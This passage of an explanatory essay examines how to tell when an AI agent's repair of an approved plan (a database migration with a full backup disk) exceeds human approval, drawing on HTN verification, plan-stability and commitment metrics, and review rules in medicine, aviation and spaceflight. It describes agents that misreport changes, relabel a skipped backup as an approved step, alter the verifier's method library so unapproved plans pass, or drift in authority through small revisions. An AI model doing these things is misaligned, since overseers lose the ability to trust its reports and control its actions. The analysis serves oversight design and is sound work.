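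*On Total-Order HTN Plan Verification with Method Preconditions* (Lin, Behnke and colleagues, 2023) adapts a standard parsing algorithm for this purpose. The algorithm first finds every task that could have produced each action. It then combines neighbouring stretches of the plan into longer ones, checking each method's preconditions, to determine whether the top-level task could have produced the whole sequence. For a library of |*M*| methods and a plan of *n* actions, the running time grows at most in proportion to |*M*| × *n*³, so a plan twice as long can take up to eight times as long to check.

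The researchers tested the program on plans from a 2020 planning competition, with a limit of ten minutes per plan. It confirmed 10,917 of 10,961 valid plans (99.6%) and rejected all 1,406 invalid ones.

Libraries without a fixed order need other techniques. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2017) built the first HTN verifier in *This Is a Solution! (. . . but Is It though?)*. It translates the problem into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when a suitable tree exists. Most of their test cases took less than 100 seconds, and the hardest took 1,123.

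Checking a repair is much easier than finding one. Höller and colleagues note that finding a valid plan that starts with a given sequence of actions is undecidable in general, which means no program can always determine whether such a plan exists. *Change the Plan* (Behnke, Höller and colleagues, 2016) studies changes that a user requests, and even quite simple ones can make the problem undecidable. A separate verifier avoids this difficulty because it only has to check a plan that already exists.

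### A test for "the same abstract plan"

In the 2017 paper, Behnke and colleagues list plan repair among the uses of their verifier, because a repaired plan must again be a solution to the original problem. Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence*, add that without verification, users have to trust that the planner's own code is correct. For an approved abstract plan, such a test could work as follows:

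1. When the reviewer approves the plan, save the approved steps, in order, as the tasks to verify. Save the method library too, with the reviewer's limits written in as preconditions.
2. After a repair, join the executed prefix to the new actions. Add any unexpected changes to the effects of the last executed action, as Rewrite does.
3. Run the verifier. If it finds a tree, the repaired plan is a refinement of the approved steps under the strict definition, and the tree shows which step each action belongs to.
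4. If it finds no tree, report that the plan is no longer a refinement of those steps.

As with repair, saving only the top-level task in step 1 could let through a plan that skips the check.

The planner can make verification easier by supplying its decomposition tree, as long as the tree identifies the exact action that each leaf stands for. Without that matching, comparing a partially ordered plan with even a known set of decompositions is NP-complete, as Behnke and colleagues proved in 2015.

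In the full-disk case, the strict test can reject a sensible repair because no method accounts for the leftover connection to the backup disk. Rewrite cannot find the repair for the same reason.

Designers can deal with this by adding methods that include failed attempts, such as "connect to the disk, find it full, then export to another company machine", but they would have to foresee each kind of failure. They can also apply the permissive definition and verify only the new actions against the unfinished steps, starting from the current state. This check accepts the repair but can miss the paused jobs.

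They can also allow task insertion, where a plan may contain actions that belong to no task. Pantůčková and Barták (2025) explain in *Parsing-based Planner for Totally Ordered HTN Planning with Task Insertion* that this gives a planner more flexibility when the hierarchy does not capture every way to achieve a task. Lauer and colleagues define a valid plan in this setting as an executable plan in which some subsequence of the actions refines the tasks.

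The history *a, b, a′, b′, c′* now passes, with *a* and *b* as insertions. The trip with four stretches of toll road and three payments also passes, because one stretch can count as an insertion. A database move that followed all four steps but also emailed the customer list to a supplier partway through would pass too. Task insertion guarantees that the plan contains the approved work, but places almost no limit on what else it can contain.

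An agent that fills in details as it goes has no complete plan to verify when step 1 fails. It could try to check whether the actions so far are the beginning of some valid plan, but Behnke and colleagues showed in 2015 that this question is only semi-decidable. A search will eventually find a valid continuation if one exists, but it may run forever if none does.

Fixing the order of the steps avoids this problem. The actions for each step are then consecutive in the plan, so the verifier can check the backup as soon as it is finished, before the agent has worked out how to copy the data.

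### Limits of the test

A verifier checks a plan against a method library, so mistakes in the library can make its result wrong. For example, if a method is missing a precondition that should have ruled out an outside storage service, the verifier can accept a plan that uses one.

The experiment by Lin and colleagues gives some idea of how much such preconditions matter. When they removed the method preconditions from the competition problems, the number of valid plans rose from 10,961 to 11,304, so 343 of the 1,406 invalid plans, or about a quarter, became valid. The proportion would differ in other domains, but removing a precondition can never make a valid plan invalid.

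A library can also be too narrow. In *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars*, Lutalo and Bercher (2026) describe writing these libraries by hand as tedious and error-prone. They study libraries whose methods lack some actions, so that a plan the user expects to be valid fails verification. Their system gives a language model the faulty library and the expected plan, and the model inserts the missing actions until the plan passes. The system repaired nearly three times as many libraries as the previous technique.

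This is useful for a designer who knows that the plan is right. It would be dangerous if the agent whose plan is being tested could do it, because adding enough actions to the methods can make an unapproved plan pass. Lutalo and Bercher do not require the repaired library to match the one the designer intended. They also mention ChatHTN, a planner that has a language model propose a new way to break down a task when no method in the library applies. If those proposals were added to the library that the verifier uses, whatever the language model suggested would pass the test. The agent must therefore be unable to change the saved copy of the library.

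Some limits are awkward to express. The engineer wanted the old server to stay untouched until the switch, a condition that applies to a whole stretch of the plan rather than to the start of a method. Barták notes that no existing hierarchical planner supports conditions that must hold throughout a sequence of states. One older parsing-based verifier does, but in tests by Lin and colleagues it confirmed only 83.6% of the valid plans within the time limit. A designer could instead add a precondition to every action that changes the old server, requiring that the switch has already happened, but this works only if the designer remembers every such action.

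The verifier cannot detect effects that the model leaves out. For example, exporting the backup to the new server might slow down another team's work there, but the repaired plan will still pass if the model has no fact for the server's load. The verifier also does not check whether the record of executed actions is accurate. If the export reported success but wrote an empty file, and nobody noticed, the verifier will treat the backup as done.

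Most verifiers begin by listing every concrete version of each action, such as one copy action for every combination of table and server. In a detailed model with many tables and servers, this list can become too long to handle. Lauer and colleagues studied verifiers that work directly with general actions such as "copy table *x* to server *y*". They found that verification is then PSPACE-complete if every method has at least one subtask. If some methods are empty, it is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take exponential time. Both results hold even when the subtasks in every method have a fixed order.

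Most plans that people approve for language-model agents have no formal model. "Check the copy" is ordinary English, with no list of methods, preconditions or effects. Before a verifier could use it, someone would have to decide whether comparing the number of rows is enough or the agent must also compare the contents. Barták regards obtaining formal models as the field's central problem and proposes research on building them automatically. Another language model could judge whether the new actions match the approved step, but its answer would be an opinion about what the words mean, whereas a verifier produces a derivation that anyone can check.

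## Which revisions go beyond what the reviewer approved?

A formal test of refinement is often unavailable, and the reviewer might still have refused a plan that passes it. A simpler approach is to measure how much the plan has changed and return to the reviewer when the change is large. Planning researchers have several such measures, but they were designed to compare planners rather than to decide when to consult a person.

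### The size of the change

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argued that a new plan should stay close to the one it replaces. The word "stability" comes from control theory, as Zaidins and colleagues note. The usual measure, which Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023), in *Plan Commitment*, set out, counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. If π is the old plan and π′ the new one, the distance between them is:

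```
d(π′, π) = (number of actions in π′ but not in π)
         + (number of actions in π but not in π′)
```

A smaller distance means a more stable repair. Fox and colleagues found that adapting the old plan gave more stable results than replanning from scratch and could also be more efficient, but they tested only changes that occurred before execution began. Goldman and colleagues tested disturbances partway through a plan and confirmed both advantages on more than 700 problems in three domains.

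Smaller revisions take less work to review. *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, by Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, uses the term "reverification complexity" for the effort of comparing a new plan with the old one. When a planetary rover changes its plan, mission controllers on Earth have to vet the new version, so small changes save them work. The distance between the two plans is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a review will take, but a poor guide to whether the new plan needs one.

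Suppose the agent exports the forty tables in the company's database with one command each. If it switches to a second company disk, all forty commands change, and the distance is 80 because forty actions disappear and forty new ones replace them. If it sends just one table to an outside address, the distance is 2. The engineer would probably not care about the change of disk, but sending the table outside breaks the limit on where customer data may go.

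A different formula can fix part of this. Goldman and colleagues measure stability with "normalized compression distance", which tests how much better a compression program does on two plans together than on each alone. Forty commands that all differ from the old ones in the same way compress well, so switching to a second disk would count as a fairly small change, but so would sending all forty tables to an outside address.

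Simple counts also don't reflect the order of actions. Talamadupula and colleagues point out that two plans with the same actions in a different order have a distance of zero. By this measure, switching users to the new server before checking the copy would not change the database plan. The researchers suggest also comparing causal links, like those SHOPFixer records. This would reveal the swap if the model listed a checked copy as a precondition of the switch.

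### Promises made to others

A plan can matter to people who never see it. In an example from Talamadupula and colleagues, a traveller going from Phoenix to Los Angeles arranges to meet a friend during a long stopover in Las Vegas. Then a cheaper fare becomes available. The traveller is committed to the meeting but not to the old flights themselves, and a new plan could keep most of the old bookings and still make the traveller miss the meeting. The traveller may also have paid for a non-refundable ticket or need to reach Los Angeles by a deadline.

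Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, tested whether staying close to the old plan also protects such commitments. They generated 48 warehouse problems in which forklifts and transports carried packages to packing stations, but packages fell off and vehicles broke down. One planner repaired each plan in three ways: as fast as possible, with as few changed actions as possible, or with as few broken commitments as possible. Commitments were facts from the old plan that involved other agents, such as the delivery of a particular package to a particular packer.

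The repairs that changed the fewest actions generally broke the most commitments, even more than planning from scratch did. Talamadupula and colleagues explain that the few changed actions may be the ones other agents were relying on, and that an action kept in the plan may no longer have the same result after the disturbance. Their test weighted every commitment equally, so it measured how many commitments each repair broke but not how much breaking them mattered.

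Babli and colleagues propose a measure called plan commitment, which compares the objects that two plans use, such as vehicles and drivers. To compare two actions, they award one point for each object in common, half a point for a different object of the same type, and one point if the action itself is the same. They divide this score by the total number of distinct objects and action names in the pair. The distance of a new action *a*′ from the old plan is one minus the best such ratio, and the distance of the whole new plan is the average over its actions:

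```
δ(a′, π)  = 1 − (best ratio of a′ with any action in π)
c(π′, π)  = average of δ(a′, π) over all actions a′ in π′
```

If the action "export the database to the backup disk" is changed to use a second disk, the new action scores one point for the database, half a point for the disk and one point for the action name. The total is 2.5 out of 4, so the distance is 0.375. If the model classifies an outside account as a different type of storage, exporting there scores 2 out of 4, and the distance is 0.5. The two changes are equal under plan stability.

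In one delivery example, agent A has planned to take a package to a city in a van, and agent B has planned to use the same van afterwards to reach a village that trucks cannot get to. A's driver becomes unavailable, and the van turns out to be in a nearby village. A could use a truck that is already on hand, with a stability distance of 10, or a new driver could fetch the van first, with a distance of 14. The first repair is more stable, but it leaves B without a van, and B loses 368 units of time. Measured by plan commitment, the second repair is better, with a distance of 0.40 against 0.57.

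Babli and colleagues ran 20 random trials in each of three domains. They recorded how often agent B could carry on with its plan after agent A's repair:

| Domain | Replanning | Stability repair | Commitment repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 15% | 20% | 65% |
| Robot navigation | 35% | 35% | 100% |
| Rovers | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the delivery trials, commitment repair cut the other agent's delay but increased the delay for the agent that made the repair. Agent A, which made the repair, lost an average of 134 time units with commitment repair and 54 with stability repair. Agent B lost an average of 95 with commitment repair and 746 with stability repair. The gap may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers designed the domains so that the agents would get in each other's way, and each method ran on a different planner.

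Plan commitment has a serious flaw as a test for approval. It averages only over the actions in the new plan, so it doesn't penalise omissions. A database plan that drops the check and changes nothing else has a distance of 0, the same as the original plan. Redundant actions that resemble the old ones can also lower the average. When Babli and colleagues guided their planner by this measure alone, some plans became too long for this reason, so they had to add a second search rule that favoured short plans.

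Talamadupula and colleagues treat commitments as "soft" goals, which a planner can break if it accepts a penalty. This makes sense for them, because a disturbance may leave no plan that keeps every commitment. Soft goals would be a bad way to represent the engineer's two limits, because the planner would break a limit whenever doing so gained more than the penalty.

### Changes to the world

Another approach is to count what the plan changes in the world. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan's disruption as the number of facts that differ between the start and the end. In one example, a truck has to deliver two packages, and two plans have the same cost. One leaves the truck at a new location and has a disruption of 6, while the other returns it to where it started and has a disruption of 4. The paper relates this to side effects in AI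 safety, where a system changes things that were not specified in its goal.

This measure would reveal effects that a comparison of actions can easily miss. If the agent deletes twenty old backups with one command, the plan gains one action, but twenty facts of the form "this backup exists" become false.

This measure also has a gap, because it compares only the first and last states. If the agent uploads customer data to an outside account and deletes that copy after the move, the upload adds nothing to the net disruption, even though the data has left the company. Pozanco and colleagues also describe a rougher version that adds up changes as the plan runs, to make the planner's search more efficient. It can count the same fact twice, and in one small example it gives 5 where the exact figure is 3. It would still be better for approval, because it counts the upload even if the agent later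 deletes the copy. Neither version distinguishes a trivial change, such as a new log file, from the loss of a backup.

### Criteria of substance

All these measures treat changes as equivalent. The alternative is to list the kinds of change that matter. Six kinds are worth considering, though none works well as a test on its own.

Dropping, adding or reordering steps is the plainest departure from the approved plan, because the reviewer read those steps. Software can detect these changes by comparing the two lists of steps, but some of them are harmless, such as an extra test for free space before the export. The comparison also would not detect an agent that keeps a step's name while doing almost none of the work. For example, the agent could "check the copy" by confirming only that a file exists on the new server, and the list would still show four steps in the right order.

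A broken limit is stronger evidence because the reviewer chose its wording and has already said that the matter is important. The agent does not have to guess how much the engineer cares about customer data leaving company machines. But limits cover only what the reviewer thought of, and neither of the engineer's limits mentions old backups. Limits also need interpretation, since a server the company rents in someone else's building may or may not count as a "company machine". The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* notes that a system can stay within its authorised scope and still cause harm if that scope was badly defined.

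A third sign that a revision goes beyond what the reviewer approved is that it needs new data, tools or permissions. The same report points out that a system can perform a task accurately while exceeding its authority. Sharma's *Why IAM Can't Describe What AI Agents Are Doing* proposes treating delegated authority as a "one-way valve", so that the authority may narrow as work proceeds but widen only with fresh approval. Software can enforce much of this because it can observe each request for access.

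This rule can be both too strict and too loose. Moving to a second company disk may need a new password, even though the engineer would not mind the move. Deleting old backups may need no new access if the agent already has full control of the backup disk. Sharma describes an agent that reconciles an invoice by reading an email, a purchase order and a finance record. The agent has a valid identity on every system it uses, but that does not show whether each action was part of the task.

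The fourth kind of revision has effects that can't be undone or that reach other people. It is too late for the reviewer to object once the agent has deleted the only copy of something, and people outside the project never agreed to bear its risks. Eisele (2026), in *Trusting an Agent Beyond Your Expertise*, uses the repair of a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, to argue that trust depends on how far a mistake could spread, what the recovery options are and who else relies on the system, as well as on confirming that the change worked.

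Approved plans contain irreversible steps too. Even switching servers is hard to undo, because users may enter new orders as soon as they switch. This criterion should therefore apply only to effects that the approved plan did not already imply. The agent also may not know who depends on what. Talamadupula and colleagues assume that the planner knows other agents' commitments, while Babli and colleagues' planner avoids needing this information by preferring to reuse the same objects. That preference would not help with old backups, because the original plan never used them.

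Cost and time are easier to check if the plan states a figure, because an agent can compare its spending or elapsed time with the limit without interpreting anything. But the engineer's plan contains no budget or deadline, and a fixed threshold would treat a trivial overrun like a serious one. A revision can also stay within budget and still go beyond what the reviewer approved, since skipping the backup costs the least. A tight time limit can encourage worse repairs. In the delivery trials, the repair that protected the other agent usually took longer, so a strict deadline could have ruled it out.

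Finally, a failure may disprove an assumption behind the approval. Suppose the disk is full because the database is ten times larger than the engineer believed. Using a second company disk would solve the immediate problem without breaking any limit, but the copy would now take all weekend, and the new server may be too small. The engineer might prefer to abandon the move even though the next action is acceptable, and none of the other criteria would reveal this.

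The objection is that people seldom write their assumptions down, and almost any failure disproves one. The engineer, for example, presumably assumed that the backup disk had room. One remedy is to record the important assumptions in the plan, such as "the database is about 200 gigabytes". Talamadupula and colleagues describe an earlier planning system by Fritz and McIlraith that attaches to each step the conditions under which the plan remains the best available, and tests them again when something unexpected happens. The same technique could also test the conditions under which a person agreed to the plan.

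A revision that breaks a limit or drops a step goes beyond the approval. One that uses a new tool or runs an hour late may also do so, depending on whether the engineer would expect to hear about it first.

### Five ways to deal with a full disk

The table applies these ideas to five possible responses. It uses the permissive definition of a refinement, which lets the agent abandon a failed attempt. It also assumes that the four approved steps are the original tasks and that the library has methods for clearing space and for exporting to any kind of storage.

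| Revision | Still a refinement? | Stated limits | New side effects | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry the export | Yes | Kept | None, if the failed attempt left nothing behind | No, up to a set number of attempts |
| Use a second company disk | Yes | Kept | Less free space on that disk | No, but report it |
| Delete old backups to make room | Yes | Kept | Permanent loss of those backups | Yes |
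| Back up to an outside cloud account | Yes, unless the library includes the limit | Broken | Customer data held outside the company | Yes |
| Skip the backup | No | Kept | None at first, but no new backup to restore if the move fails | Yes |

Checking whether a revision still refines the approved plan catches the skipped backup but may miss the other revisions. Only the cloud account is caught by checking against the stated limits. Deleting old backups passes both checks and can be detected only by its effect on something the plan never mentioned.

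Plan stability ranks the five revisions differently. The original step 1 had three actions: connect to the disk, write the export and test it. Retrying changes none of them, for a distance of 0. Deleting the old backups adds one action, for a distance of 1, and skipping the backup removes three, for a distance of 3. Using the second disk or the cloud account removes all three actions and adds three new ones, for a distance of 6. A threshold high enough to allow the second disk would therefore allow every other revision in the table.

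The answers in the last column depend on details. For example, a retry on a full disk will fail again unless something has freed space.

The second disk is acceptable if the project controls it and the same people can read it. If every employee has access, the data is still on a company machine but many more people can see it. If the disk belongs to another team, that team might need the space.

The agent may not need new approval to delete old backups if a company rule already lets the backup program remove anything older than 90 days, because someone with the authority to decide has already allowed it. Without such a rule, the agent cannot tell whether an auditor or another team needs those files.

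To use the cloud account, the agent has to ask the engineer to lift a limit as well as approve a new storage location, and the request should say so. "The backup disk is full, so the backup will go to alternative storage" is true, but it leaves out the most important fact, which is that approval would lift the limit.

Skipping the backup might be reasonable if last night's backup is intact, and the engineer may well agree to rely on it. The danger is that the agent relabels the change as "step 1: use last night's backup". The list would still have four steps and look like the approved plan, although today's orders are not in any backup.

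### Who decides whether a change is material

An agent that applied these criteria itself would be judging its own repair. Soto (2026) argues against this in *When One Task Becomes Another*, because an agent can keep a legitimate goal while inventing workarounds that exceed the authority it received for the original task. Soto proposes that an external system require new authorisation at each "material" transition from one task to another. That system would then decide whether a new action is permitted, instead of leaving the decision to an agent that is trying to finish the task.

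Soto also distinguishes failures of task lineage (how a new task descends from the original one) from failures to identify the scope of the authority, and argues that they need different controls. The database move shows how the two might differ. If nobody can trace an upload back to the approved step that led to it, nobody can judge whether that step covers it. A good record would solve this. Even with a perfect record, though, someone could misjudge whether "back it up" covers an outside account, and a clearer approval would remedy that.

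There are good reasons to have something other than the agent decide whether a revision goes beyond what the reviewer approved. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* observes that a person who loses authority partway through a task stops, whereas an agent that cannot refer the matter to someone carries on. Sharma recommends letting the model suggest the next step while the company keeps control of credentials, policy checks and the tools that carry out the step. People can also set the rules before anything fails, when nobody is under pressure to finish the job.

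Whether a revision is "material" is itself a judgement. Even if another system makes the decision, someone still has to write its rules or choose a model to apply them. The A2A protocol, a set of rules for communication between AI agents, illustrates the difficulty. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), it lets an agent pause when a step exceeds its authority. If another agent assigned the task, that agent can pause too, and so on until the request reaches a person.

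But the protocol leaves it to the people who build each system to define the scope of the resulting authorisation, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. AGNTCY gives two examples of when an agent should pause: when it lacks an access token, and when it is about to do something destructive that needs a human. The second case is less clear-cut, because people can disagree about whether an action is destructive, particularly if the files it deletes may exist elsewhere.

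The objection limits what an external system can do reliably, but it does not defeat Soto's proposal. An external system can recognise a missing step, a delete command or an address outside the company without judging how important each one is, so someone can list these signs in advance and treat any of them as material. It is much harder to write a rule for whether a check is thorough enough or whether the engineer's reasons for the move still hold. A separate model or person would have to judge that, often knowing less about the situation than the agent does.

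An external system can also be too cautious. It might stop the agent from deleting a file the agent created a minute earlier, because it checks only the delete command. Each needless interruption takes some of the reviewer's attention. Soto's argument about who should decide is therefore stronger than the argument about which revisions should count as material.

### Small changes that add up

Even a good rule for single revisions can miss a series of them. Consider three that the agent might make during the database move:

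1. The second company disk is too small for the whole database. The agent backs up only the tables that have changed this year, since an archive already holds the others.
2. Reading from the old server slows it down for users. The agent therefore copies the data to the new server from the backup.
3. Checking the copy against the old server would slow it down again, so the agent checks it against the backup.

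Each revision has a sensible reason. The plan still has four steps in the right order, the data stays on company machines, and the old server is untouched. But the new server is missing every table that did not change this year. The check passes because the backup lacks the same tables, and the agent then switches users to an incomplete database.

*When AI Agents Fail People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Tech Policy Press) describes the general problem as detecting when individually permissible operations are drifting toward an outcome that no human authorised. An agent's scope can also widen without any single decision to revise the plan. *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI* (Architecture and Governance) uses the term "authority drift" for agents whose actions gradually expand as they gain software connections or accumulate memory, although nobody changed the policy.

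Whether a revision needs new approval depends partly on which earlier plan it is compared with. Suppose a system asks for approval only when a revision changes more than five actions from the previous version. Eight revisions of four actions each would all pass, yet the final plan could differ from the approved one by 32 actions. If the system instead compared every version with the plan the person approved, it would ask again once the total difference exceeded five actions. The same applies to permissions and to cost, where ten small overruns can double a budget.

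However, comparing the revised plan with the original might not catch the missing tables, because the harm comes from how the three revisions interact, and a list of differences would show three reasonable changes. A more effective check would test the outcome by requiring every table on the old server to be on the new one before users switch. Tech Policy Press describes a Google DeepMind framework that goes further and advises against assigning any task whose outcome software cannot verify. That rule would work well for missing tables, but it would exclude much ordinary work. For instance, no program can confirm that nobody will need the old backups.

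Asking a person to approve each change does not solve the problem by itself. If the engineer sees only the latest revision each time, all three may look fine, and each approved revision becomes the baseline for the next. The engineer would then have approved every change without ever agreeing to move only part of the database. A request for approval should therefore show the original plan, all the changes since then and their combined effect.

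## How do medicine, aviation and spaceflight handle changes to approved plans?

Medical researchers, pilots and spacecraft operators also work from plans that someone else has approved and that have to change partway through. In the United States, written rules specify who may call a change minor and whether the work must wait for a review. The rules show what is required, but not how often people follow them.

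### Medical research: review comes first

A committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most studies on people that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or funds before the studies begin. The board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may give the board information but may not take part in the review.

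Investigators then have to follow the approved study plan, or protocol. Under section 46.108 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the board must have procedures to ensure that investigators report proposed changes promptly and keep to the approved version until the board has reviewed and approved the changes. The only exception is a change needed to remove an apparent immediate hazard to a subject. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has the same exception in its own rule (eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations).

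The exception covers dangers to people but not threats to the study. If a trial drug unexpectedly makes participants faint, the investigator can stop giving it at once. If a laboratory machine breaks, the investigator can't switch to a different test without review, even if waiting means losing data.

FDA's draft guidance *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024) recommends that investigators report an emergency change as a deviation from the approved plan if they make it before the board approves it. In device studies, they must notify the board and the sponsor (the company or person responsible for the study) within five working days of the emergency.

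Institutions add their own requirements for emergency changes made without approval. UW–Madison IRB's *Changes to Eliminate an Apparent Immediate Hazard to Subjects* gives investigators five business days for device studies, and fourteen for all others, to file a formal change of protocol and a report explaining what they changed and why it could not wait. The emergency does not make the new plan an approved one. Under Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Organization Policy on Review of Changes in Approved Research* (2025), the board must then decide whether the modified study is consistent with participants' continued welfare.

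### Minor changes and who gets to define them

A minor change to a study still needs approval before it happens, but fewer people have to review it. Under section 46.110 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the chair of the board, or one or more experienced members the chair picks, can do an "expedited review". These reviewers can approve the change or ask for modifications, but only the full board can reject the research. The board must have a way to keep all its members informed of expedited approvals.

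Deciding what counts as a minor change has proved difficult. In 2011, an advisory committee to HHS pointed out that two federal offices interpreted the same wording differently. The FDA considered a change more than minor if it increased the risk to subjects, while the HHS office that oversees human research did so if the change materially affected the assessment of risks and benefits. A slight increase in risk that left the overall balance intact could therefore be minor to the HHS office but not to the FDA.

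The committee proposed a single definition of a minor change, as one that does not materially increase risk, reduce benefit or reduce scientific merit. Its examples included recruiting 105 people instead of 100, reordering the questions in a psychology questionnaire, and extending the follow-up in a study of heart stents from 12 months to 60. Correcting a spelling mistake in the protocol would need no further review, but even an administrative change to the consent form would need at least an expedited review. Participants read and agree to the consent form, much as the engineer read and agreed to the four steps of the database plan.

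Resnik, Babson and Dinse (2012), in *Minor Changes to Previously Approved Research*, found that definitions of a minor change also varied considerably between the policies of leading US research institutions. Even with trained reviewers and a shared body of law, these institutions did not settle on one definition, so a company that tells an agent to "ask about major changes" should not expect the phrase to have an obvious meaning.

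When an investigator wants to make a change, a reviewer from the board has the final say on whether it is minor. The board must also decide which projects need someone other than the investigators to confirm that nothing material has changed since the last review. This guards against silent replacement because it does not rely on investigators to report their own changes.

Sometimes the people making a change also classify it. In device studies, the sponsor can make certain changes without prior FDA approval and report them in a "5-day notice". The sponsor initially decides whether a change qualifies. To qualify, it must not affect the validity of the data, the balance of risk and benefit on which the approval was based, the study's scientific soundness, or the subjects' rights, safety or welfare.

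The FDA draft recommends that sponsors specify in the protocol which types of deviation they will treat as important. Failing to run a safety test would be important, while a visit slightly outside its scheduled window usually would not. Sponsors should still review the types and numbers of less important deviations and reclassify them if a pattern warrants it. This review partly addresses the problem of small changes that add up.

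The same draft advises sponsors to write more flexibility into the protocol, such as wider visit windows, so that investigators seldom need to depart from it on purpose. Most deviations are unintentional, and people commonly discover them only afterwards, as when a monitor finds that an investigator skipped a required test. A separate recommendation from HHS distinguishes deviations that someone chooses, those that staff foresee but cannot prevent, and those that come to light later. Nobody can seek advance approval for a deviation they haven't noticed, so studies also need monitoring.

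### Aviation: ask the controller, except in danger

In controlled airspace, a clearance is an air traffic controller's authorisation for an aircraft to proceed under specified conditions. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*, its purpose is to prevent collisions between known aircraft, and controllers base it on the traffic and airport conditions they know about. A clearance does not permit a pilot to break other rules or fly unsafely.

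Section 91.123 of the aviation regulations, which appears in eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, lets a pilot deviate from a clearance in three circumstances:

- The controller has issued an amended clearance.
- An emergency exists.
- The aircraft's collision-avoidance system has issued a "resolution advisory", which tells the pilot how to manoeuvre away from another aircraft.

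A pilot who is unsure what a clearance means must ask the controller immediately. Outside Class A airspace, which covers high altitudes, a pilot can cancel an instrument flight plan and continue under visual flight rules if the weather allows.

A pilot who sees a thunderstorm ahead that does not yet threaten the aircraft has to request a new route, even if a left turn looks safe from the cockpit, because the controller may know of another aircraft there. If the storm becomes an immediate danger, the pilot can turn before getting approval. The FAA's *Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities* directs pilots who need to deviate to advise controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance.

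The collision exception began as a policy while the warning system was being introduced. FAA's *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* (1995) made it a formal rule and confirmed that it applies even when there is no emergency. A specific signal from an instrument is sufficient, so the pilot does not have to decide whether the situation is serious enough. This makes the exception quicker to use and harder to apply too broadly than one that depends on the pilot's judgement.

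A pilot who deviates in an emergency or because of a collision alert must notify controllers as soon as possible. A written report, due within 48 hours, is required only if the pilot received priority in an emergency without breaking any of the relevant rules and the manager of the air traffic facility requests the report.

### AI medical devices: approval for future changes

Makers of medical devices can use a predetermined change control plan to get approval for some changes before they make them. These are changes to a product rather than to a plan already under way, but the arrangement is relevant here because it makes advance approval a legal mechanism with a fairly exact test.

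A maker that wants to significantly change an approved medical device normally has to send the FDA a new submission. In December 2022, Congress added an exception to the U.S. Code for changes that are consistent with a change control plan the FDA has already authorised. The exception applies to all kinds of device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI, whose makers may want to retrain a model as new data arrives.

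FDA staff explained an earlier version of the guidance in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific modifications. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks fixed in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each modification and of all of them together. When the time comes to make a change, the maker has to answer two questions:

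1. Does the plan list this modification?
2. Did the maker follow the plan's methods, and does the result meet its performance requirements?

If both answers are yes, the maker can release the modified device and record the decision in its quality system. If either answer is no, the maker has to assess the change under the ordinary rules, which will usually require a new submission before release.

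The webinar's example is an imaging system that uses AI to highlight possible cancers and comes packaged with an imaging drug. Its plan allows faster detection as long as the system's sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it leaves alone) stay above set levels. The maker retrains the software and makes image processing 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, so that change can go ahead. The maker also wants to change the drug's dose. This needs a new submission because the plan does not mention doses and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

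Here the maker classifies its own changes, but it uses criteria that the FDA has reviewed. FDA staff recommend that a plan contain a limited number of specific modifications that the maker can test. A plan that allowed "reasonable improvements" would leave the maker to decide what was reasonable.

Makers often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. If the predicate has changed under one of these plans, the law requires makers to compare the new device with the version from before those changes. This limits gradual drift from one device to the next.

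Specific modifications are harder to list for generative AI. In *FDA Perspective*, a presentation on mental health devices, Guerrieri (2025) asked how specific a plan can be for this technology and what boundaries should limit automatic updates. An agent that invents its own repairs raises the same difficulty. A person can easily approve "use another company disk if the first is full" in advance, but nobody can list every workaround a language model might produce.

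### Perseverance: a schedule with room to move

A rover on Mars cannot wait for Earth to approve every small delay. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020), written before Perseverance landed, describes how the mission intended to schedule activities, first with Copilot, a program on the ground, and later with a scheduler on the rover that uses the same core algorithm.

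People on the ground would still supply the input plan, and the schedule would have to satisfy that plan's constraints. The rover could adjust the schedule when an activity took more or less time than expected. Without that ability, the science team has to allow generous time for each activity, and some of it is wasted when the work finishes early. Adjusting the schedule was meant to let the rover do more in the same period.

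Because the ground and onboard schedulers share an algorithm, the rover team could use the ground tools to predict how the onboard scheduler might handle a plan before sending it, and later to help reconstruct what the scheduler had done. The team could therefore examine the schedules a plan might produce, while the engineer approving the database move sees only four short steps. A language-model agent can give different answers to the same request, so a rehearsal would be a weaker guide to what it will do.

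Freedom over timing is narrow and does not cover emergencies. Spacecraft generally handle those with separate fault-protection software that puts the craft into a safe state until people on Earth send instructions.

### The four arrangements compared

| | Who classifies a change | Approved in advance | In an emergency | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-subjects research | Usually the review board; the sponsor first, for some device-study changes | The protocol and any flexibility in it | Investigators may remove an apparent immediate hazard to a subject | Prompt report to the board |
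| Air traffic | The controller; the pilot in an emergency | The clearance | The pilot may deviate; a collision alert also permits it | Notice to controllers as soon as possible |
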